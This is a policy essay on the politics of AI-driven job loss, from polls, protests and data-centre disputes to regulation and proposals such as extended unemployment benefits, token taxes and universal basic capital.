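Most Americans fear job losses that have not yet happened. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published by Reuters in August 2025, in which more than 70 percent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In the same poll, about 77 percent feared that people would use AI to stir up political chaos, and 61 percent worried about the electricity it needs. The poll did not measure whether these worries would change anyone's vote.

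The most effective opposition has been local opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. Residents object to higher power bills, noise, water use and the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Few of these residents had lost work to AI. Many would oppose any large industrial building near their homes, although AI companies' wealth makes it easier to argue that others are paying for the companies' growth.

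National politicians have linked these complaints to fears about job losses. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The forecast is weak because his staff produced it by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation machines could do. A few months later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. Sanders has argued for decades that a few billionaires take too much of the country's wealth, and he presents AI as the latest example.

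Fears about AI safety have led to the most disruptive protests, though they have been small. Members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on AI more capable than people, have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Police arrested some protesters, and one went to jail. The group lists mass job loss among its concerns, but it exists mainly because its members believe such AI could kill everyone.

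A few people have turned to violence. Crowds burned driverless Waymo taxis in San Francisco in 2024 and in Los Angeles in 2025, though the Los Angeles fires took place during protests against immigration raids and were not simply attacks on AI. In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors said the suspect had written about AI causing human extinction. The same month someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. These crimes are serious but isolated, and nothing since 2022 resembles the Luddite or Swing campaigns.

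### AI in the elections

Power bills became an issue in American elections before job losses did. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in a state with many new data centres. In the midterm elections of November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and a region central to the data-centre industry changed parties for the first time in 36 years, according to election coverage linked from *美国10月挑战者企业裁员43994人* (2026), a report on American layoffs by the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

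AI was probably a minor cause of the national result. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, prices were rising faster than pay, and the United States was in conflict with Iran. Separating the effect of data centres or AI layoffs from these factors would require comparing districts, as researchers did for Chinese imports.

The AI industry expected AI to matter in politics, and its money went to opposing sides. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a rival group that supports stronger safeguards, but displaced workers had no comparable organisation.

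### How politicians talk about AI and work

Elected politicians have been slower than the public to treat AI as a threat to jobs. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 that might concern AI, and a language model identified 5,317 of these as about AI and work. The model labelled each speech by whether the speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and by what the speaker wanted done. A person also read 538 speeches and agreed with the model about relevance almost 98 percent of the time.

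Speeches that might concern AI rose from 1.06 percent of the total in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026, and the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18 to 34 percent. Speeches about AI and work therefore tripled from about 0.2 percent of all speeches to nearly 0.6 percent, which was still marginal.

When speakers proposed a response, it was most often to promote AI:

| Response | Share of mentions (%) | Examples |
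|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2 | Support for firms, infrastructure |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8 | Worker consultation, limits on surveillance, taxes on robots |
| Training | 20.6 | Reskilling, lessons in using AI |
| Compensation | 2.3 | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

Parties split on AI in line with their older positions. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view presented AI as a threat to work, and these parties mostly wanted restrictions. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats presented it as an opportunity in at least eight in ten speeches. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, even after accounting for ideology.

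Speakers from radical-right parties praised AI almost as much as mainstream conservatives did, citing national strength and the danger of falling behind. This is surprising because earlier research had found that workers whose jobs machines could do are more likely to support these parties. The parties' position leaves many worried voters without a party that shares their view of AI, which a politician could exploit quickly if job losses grew. The rise of the Tea Party after the financial crisis suggests how fast a party can change once voters are angry.

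The low figure for compensation would leave out a politician who defended unemployment benefits without mentioning AI, although those benefits would help people who lost work to it. The data also cover speeches rather than laws, and they end before the main American events of summer 2026. But the figure shows that almost nobody in parliament was preparing voters for the kind of bargain that Germany and Spain offered their coal miners.

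### What has happened to the rules

Rules on AI have both grown and shrunk since President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order in January 2025.

| Date | Measure | Effect on rules |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | US Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Protects them |
| September 2025 | California passes a safety law for the most advanced models | Strengthens them |
| November 2025 | European Commission proposes delaying part of the EU's AI Act | Would weaken them |
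| December 2025 | Trump orders federal action against state AI laws | Weakens them |
| December 2025 | New York passes a safety law similar to California's | Strengthens them |
| June 2026 | US sets up early government access to new models | Strengthens them, without a law |

The Senate vote was the AI industry's clearest defeat. The House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters of the ban tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn. Trump then issued his December order. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he used it to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept them.

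Public opinion probably helped to defeat the proposed bans on state AI laws, because few senators thought shielding AI companies would win them votes. State officials defended their right to legislate, and campaigners warned that a ban would remove protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI could copy. Fear for jobs was not the main argument, and about nine-tenths of the job cuts that employers have blamed on AI came after the July 2025 vote.

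The new state laws also focused on safety rather than employment, and they do little for workers whose employers buy AI systems. California's law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law after negotiating changes that softened it.

The European proposal affects workers more directly. The AI Act classes software that firms use to hire or manage staff as high-risk, and requires its makers to test it and allow human oversight. The Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, arguing that companies lacked the technical standards they needed and that Europe had to become more competitive. Pressure from firms and fear of falling behind thus weakened protections for workers, whose anger was still too diffuse to prevent this.

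The American framework of June 2026 was the largest change. In his order, Trump invited AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any intention to require a licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

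That change followed alarm among bankers and security officials over Anthropic's Mythos model and had little to do with public anger. The framework contains nothing about employment, although AI-attributed layoffs had peaked in May.

Pressure from workers has had the most effect outside legislatures. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023, and their contract now stops studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. They succeeded because they had a strong union and could halt production by striking, which young people who have not been hired cannot do.

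On balance, public pressure has slightly strengthened AI rules so far, mainly by making it politically risky to abolish them. Some people fear that it would weaken the rules in a painful transition, but this is untested because unemployment is still low. The gains are uneven. Opposition to a data centre can stop its construction without making any model safer, because the company can build elsewhere. The strictest federal control on AI models rests on an executive order and on powers that Congress granted to control exports, and a new president could end it as quickly as Trump ended Biden's.

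## Compensation plans written for AI

By December 2026, American politicians, researchers and AI companies had proposed many ways to support people who lose work to AI, but Congress had passed none of them. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the proposals into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Brakes slow the automation of jobs. Steers push workers and employers towards choices less vulnerable to automation, such as careers in nursing or the building trades. Buffers, such as unemployment benefits, reduce the harm to people who lose out. Shifts change who owns the wealth AI creates, or how much people need to work.

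Most of the proposals that have become law are state restrictions on AI use. In 2025 Illinois barred AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals. A politically mixed group of states has followed a 2024 Californian law requiring human judgement in sensitive decisions, such as what a health insurer will pay for. These laws protect some jobs at little public cost, but they don't compensate people who have already lost their jobs.

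### Longer and wider unemployment benefits

The leading proposal in Congress to cushion workers is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced on 23 October 2026. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that the bill would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary widely between states, and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now.

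Someone who earned $60,000 a year and stays out of work can collect about $15,000 over 26 weeks in Massachusetts. In Florida, the same person can collect at most $3,300 when unemployment is low, because the state pays no more than $275 a week for 12 weeks. A full year at half pay would be $30,000, so covering a million such people for the whole year would cost the government $30 billion.

The 8.5 percent threshold is high. National unemployment has reached it in only four periods since the Second World War, and reaching it in November 2026 would have taken about 7.6 million more unemployed Americans. Andy Hall guessed that a rise of two percentage points could be enough for a backlash. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses and could reintroduce it, but President Trump could veto it.

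Even a generous benefit fails to reach many people. Equitable Growth notes that some who qualify never claim because the rules confuse them or the application is too complicated. Graduates who have never had a job usually do not qualify. In a separate paper, Equitable Growth argues for strengthening social insurance so that new and returning jobseekers can also afford to search or retrain.

Other plans add to unemployment insurance instead of only extending it. In May 2026, the centrist think tank Third Way proposed a national minimum benefit with automatic triggers, along with federal wage insurance. The triggers would save time because Congress would not have to vote during a crisis. The economist Ioana Marinescu, who co-wrote the study of Alaska's dividend, goes further in *Resilient by Design*. Her AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits,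 retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, a second tier would guarantee an income, with less emphasis on getting people back to work.

In October 2026 Robert Litan, who had proposed wage insurance with Robert Lawrence in 1986, published a costed plan for "transition insurance" (*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*). A month later Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued against waiting until the pace of job losses is clear. Leibenluft similarly concludes from the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), whose first applicants waited seven years for an approval, that aid should match the scale of the losses, arrive fast and let workers choose their own next step.

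Private funding is small by comparison. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, launched a $500 million fund for workers in 2026. At TAA's typical cost of $22,500 per recipient, it would support about 22,000 people. Employers blamed AI for more than six times that many job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, Raimondo warns that a few new trillionaires alongside very high unemployment could lead to "rioting in the streets".

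Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon oppose the whole approach in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, arguing that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions idle. TAA gives them some support, because people who drew its extended payments without training did worse than similar workers. Marinescu answers that research generally finds safety nets discourage work only to a limited extent, and that this matters less when there are few jobs to take.

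In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez proposes that unions administer jobless benefits and retraining, which would give workers across the country a reason to join one. Unions already run unemployment funds in Denmark and Sweden, where most workers are union members. Fewer than 6 percent of American private-sector workers are, and Brookings found that the workers most exposed to AI are the least unionised. The plan would be slow to build, but it might eventually give office workers an organisation to bargain for them, as coal miners had.

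### Proving that AI caused a layoff

A scheme reserved for people displaced by AI has to identify them. Suppose an accounting firm with ten bookkeepers loses clients to an AI-using rival, buys its own AI software, and cuts three jobs in a year of high interest rates. Any of these causes may have been enough to eliminate a job, and the firm may not know which one did. When a fourth bookkeeper retires, the firm does not replace her. A young applicant may have missed out on that job because of AI, but has no layoff to report.

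Statistics cannot show whether AI caused a particular layoff. According to Brookings, every existing tracker relies on indirect signs, such as layoffs in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Tariffs, oil prices, weak consumer confidence and over-hiring during the pandemic could produce the same signs. Several states and a bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make employers disclose layoffs related to AI. That would improve the data, but employers' answers would become less reliable once taxes or benefits depended on them. Employers would cite weak sales if blaming AI brought a new tax, and would cite AI if that brought their workers better benefits at public expense.

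The problem is worse because such layoffs are rare. Employers attribute under 1 percent of American layoffs to AI. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 laid-off workers lost their jobs because of AI, and investigators judge the cause correctly in nine cases out of ten. They would approve 9 of the 10 real cases and wrongly approve 99 of the other 990, so only one approval in twelve would be right. If AI caused half of all layoffs, nine approvals in ten would be right, but by then the government could help every laid-off worker for only about twice the cost of helping those approved.

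GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* suggests automation adjustment assistance that could grow with need. The programme would face this problem if it covered only job losses from automation. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids it by proposing stronger support for people who lose a job "for any reason". The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also favours ordinary help, noting that industrial robots lowered American employment between 1990 and 2007 without causing mass unemployment.

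Helping all laid-off workers costs more, but many find a new job quickly and would draw little. Dropping the eligibility test also avoids the refusals that may have angered workers under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

### Taxing the use of AI

Displacement would reduce revenue from the wage taxes that usually pay for such benefits. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that, as the population ages, displacement would also leave fewer people paying into Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people. Many proposals would therefore tax AI.

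A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies usually bill by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage to the bill at the point of sale. With a 10 percent tax, a provider that charges $1 would pay the government 10 cents. The country where the customer uses the model would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also gain revenue. A profit tax gives them little, because multinational companies can record their profits in low-tax countries.

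Companies could under-report tokens, so the cloud firms that run the models would check the figures. If a check from outside the model failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use. As a last resort, they would inspect the model itself. The scheme has no settled way to tax companies that run models on their own computers.

Irwin and colleagues would apply a token tax only to final consumption, such as a person's chatbot subscription, and exempt AI that a business uses to produce something else. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also distinguish final AI services from productive investment, which they do not want to discourage. The exemption protects investment, but it also covers the use of AI most likely to displace workers. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI, for example, would pay no token tax because it uses the AI to sell insurance.

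Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants nearly the opposite. He argues in The American Prospect for taxing AI providers, with higher rates for AI that big corporations use. He aims partly to save jobs, since an employer who replaces a worker with a machine stops paying payroll tax. Revenue would rise with AI use even if layoffs came before AI companies made a profit.

A token tax may raise disappointingly little. Suppose AI that costs $5,000 a year takes over the work of a clerk who earned $45,000. A 10 percent token tax raises $500, but the government loses about $6,900 in payroll taxes on the clerk's wage. The token tax would have to be nearly 140 percent to replace that revenue. If the employer keeps the whole saving as profit, the 21 percent corporate tax brings in about another $9,000, although that money does not go to Social Security. The government loses most of that $9,000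 too if competition forces the employer to pass the saving on to customers, or if the employer books the profit in another country.

### Shares in AI companies and a dividend

If displaced workers cannot find new paid work, their unemployment benefits run out and wage insurance has no new wage to top up. Universal basic capital is meant to address this by giving every resident a claim on the income from companies or machines instead of a fixed sum of cash. One version would require large firms to transfer some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal, non-transferable shares to everyone. If people could sell their shares, many would do so when money was short, and ownership would become concentrated again.

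AI companies have also proposed compensation plans, according to Brookings. Anthropic published an economic policy framework in June 2026, organised by how severe the disruption turns out to be. It includes a form of wage insurance, and capital accounts for every American that would be set up in advance to share the gains. An OpenAI white paper described a public wealth fund that would give people a stake in AI companies, but it did not endorse specific proposals. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and its AI division, has suggested similar large transfers.

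The amounts would be small at first. Brookings puts Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX each at around $1 trillion or more. At $1 trillion each, a fund that took 10 percent of all three would hold $300 billion, or about $880 for each of 340 million Americans. Drawing 5 percent a year, as Alaska does, would pay each person $44. The companies would have to be worth about 23 times as much for the fund to pay each person $1,000 a year. The shares work better as insurance, because they would pay most if AI profits soared and wages did not.

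Households could also build up their own capital. Greenberg Gelbwaser (2025), a former chief economist at Israel's finance ministry, studied policies for this across rich countries and found that the potential benefit was largest where people save little, social protection is weak and the population is ageing. Low-paid people have little to save, so such a policy would need public contributions to reach them.

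Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, doubts that cash or shares should be the goal. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, published in Democracy Journal, he argues for "universal economic dignity" instead of a universal basic income. A dividend restores spending power but not the standing people lose when they lose a career.

### Which policies fade as automation spreads

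*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026) compares these policies as AI moves from doing some tasks to doing all of them. In its model, production needs both physical capital, such as buildings, chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Neither is much use without the other, and most of the income goes to whichever is scarce.

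A delivery company needs vans and drivers. As long as only people can drive, drivers and van owners share the income. Once software can do part of the job, the software maker may earn a lot for a time. But software costs little to copy, so its price falls, and more of the income goes to the drivers who still do what software cannot. If software can do the whole job, the drivers lose their share, and the van owners take nearly all the income because vans are then the scarce input.

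The model therefore predicts that AI software's share of national income rises and then falls towards zero. A tax on it fades for the same reason. The table shows each policy's effect on income inequality when the government pays the revenue out equally:

| Policy | At first | Later, if some tasks still need people | Later, if AI can do every essential task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Reduces it, perhaps more than a capital tax | No lasting effect | No lasting effect |
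| Consumption tax | Reduces it less | Weaker lasting effect | Weaker effect, which may fail |
| Energy or land tax | Not modelled | Weaker lasting effect | Weaker lasting effect |
| Tax on capital, chips and robots | Reduces it | Lasts | Lasts |
| Universal basic capital | Reduces it | Lasts | Lasts |

A consumption tax may fail in the last stage because AI systems could use much of the output themselves, for example to build more data centres, and the tax would not reach that use. Korinek and Lockwood expect that governments will eventually need to tax the resources these systems accumulate.

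The tax on capital can be very effective in the last stage. Suppose all income comes from capital and averages $100,000 a person, and one person receives $1 million while another receives nothing. A 40 percent tax, shared equally, gives everyone $40,000. The two then have $640,000 and $40,000, so the gap between them falls from $1 million to $600,000. The payment has to rise with capital income, or it will become a smaller share of income as the economy grows, much as inflation eroded Iran's payment. Universal basic capital needs no such adjustment, because people own the source of the income. Both policies work better with international agreement, since owners can move capital abroad.

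The model predicts the direction of changes but not their timing or size, and its result for token taxes may be too pessimistic. It treats AI software as separate from the chips that run it, but a customer's token bill pays for both. A real token tax would therefore fall partly on chips, which become scarce and valuable in the model. If a few AI companies kept enough market power to hold prices up, their share would also shrink more slowly. A tax that worked for ten years and then faded could still pay for help during the most painful part of the transition.

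### Fast plans and lasting plans

The plans that could pay people soonest depend most on other jobs being available:

| Plan | Reach | Speed | Income restored | If few jobs are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Laid-off workers who qualify and apply | Weeks, through existing offices | Often about half, for up to a year | Run out |
| Wage insurance | People who find worse-paid work | Once a new job starts | Up to about half the gap, temporarily | Pays almost nobody |
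| Retraining | People who enrol | Months or years | None until they find work | Mostly fails |
| Token tax paid out equally | Everyone | After a new tax starts | Small for someone who lost a job | Still pays, perhaps for a limited time |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone | Years to build up | Very little at first | Pays more as AI profits grow |
| Income guarantee | Everyone below the guaranteed level | Fast, once officials can check incomes | Up to the guaranteed level | Still pays |

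Anthropic and Marinescu both address this by preparing different measures for different scenarios. The difficulty is deciding when to switch. Unemployment is the obvious signal, but it can fall when people leave the labour force, as it did in November 2026. A trigger based on the share of people in work would also reflect those who had given up looking. But that share also falls as a population ages, so officials would need to track it separately for working-age people.

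An income guarantee scores well throughout the table but costs the most. Guaranteeing $20,000 a year to 10 million people with no other income would cost $200 billion a year. It would also cover graduates who had never worked, whom most of the other quick plans leave out.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

Irwin and colleagues raise a political objection that applies to all taxes on AI, including their own. Governments now respond to citizens partly because they need them to work and pay taxes. If AI did most of the work, the state could depend on revenue from a few companies and lose its reason to look after everyone else. They compare this with rentier states, which depend mainly on income from oil or other resources, and draw on a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues about how people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them.

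They write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Saudi case supports a different version of the argument. The government charges no income tax on its citizens' wages and provides them with public services and many jobs, but it holds no national elections. People in a state funded by AI might likewise live comfortably but have little say over how the state governs AI.

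Irwin and colleagues argue that countries should pass a token tax early, while governments still need their citizens. An early law would set expectations, but it would also begin the dependence they fear, and a later government could repeal it. The constitutional protection of the Alaska Permanent Fund's principal survived a budget crisis, but the state's 1982 dividend formula did not. A constitutional rule is therefore a better safeguard than an early tax.

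Alaska is also the best evidence against the objection. The state lives largely on oil and investments, but its voters still elect its governors and forced one to back down over budget cuts in 2019. Norway has a much larger oil fund and remains a strong democracy. Both places had elections and courts before the oil money arrived, which suggests that revenue from AI would do less damage in an established democracy than in a weak one. But both still needed their people to work. Strikes and the fear of unrest have won concessions from governments and employers, and those threats would lose force if AI could keep the economy running without workers.

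Governments could also avoid depending on one source of revenue. Individual income and payroll taxes supply about four-fifths of American federal revenue, so AI companies are far from replacing individual taxpayers. Universal basic capital would send AI income to citizens first, and the state would then have to tax them. But it would also give every voter a financial interest in AI companies, which might make strict safety rules less popular.

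The conflict is sharpest in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. As Growiec and colleagues describe the plan, countries would cap the number of chips and robots, sell tradable permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". The cap would both slow AI and fund compensation. But a government under pressure to raise the dividend, which is meant to keep people calm, could sell more permits and so weaken the limit on AI.
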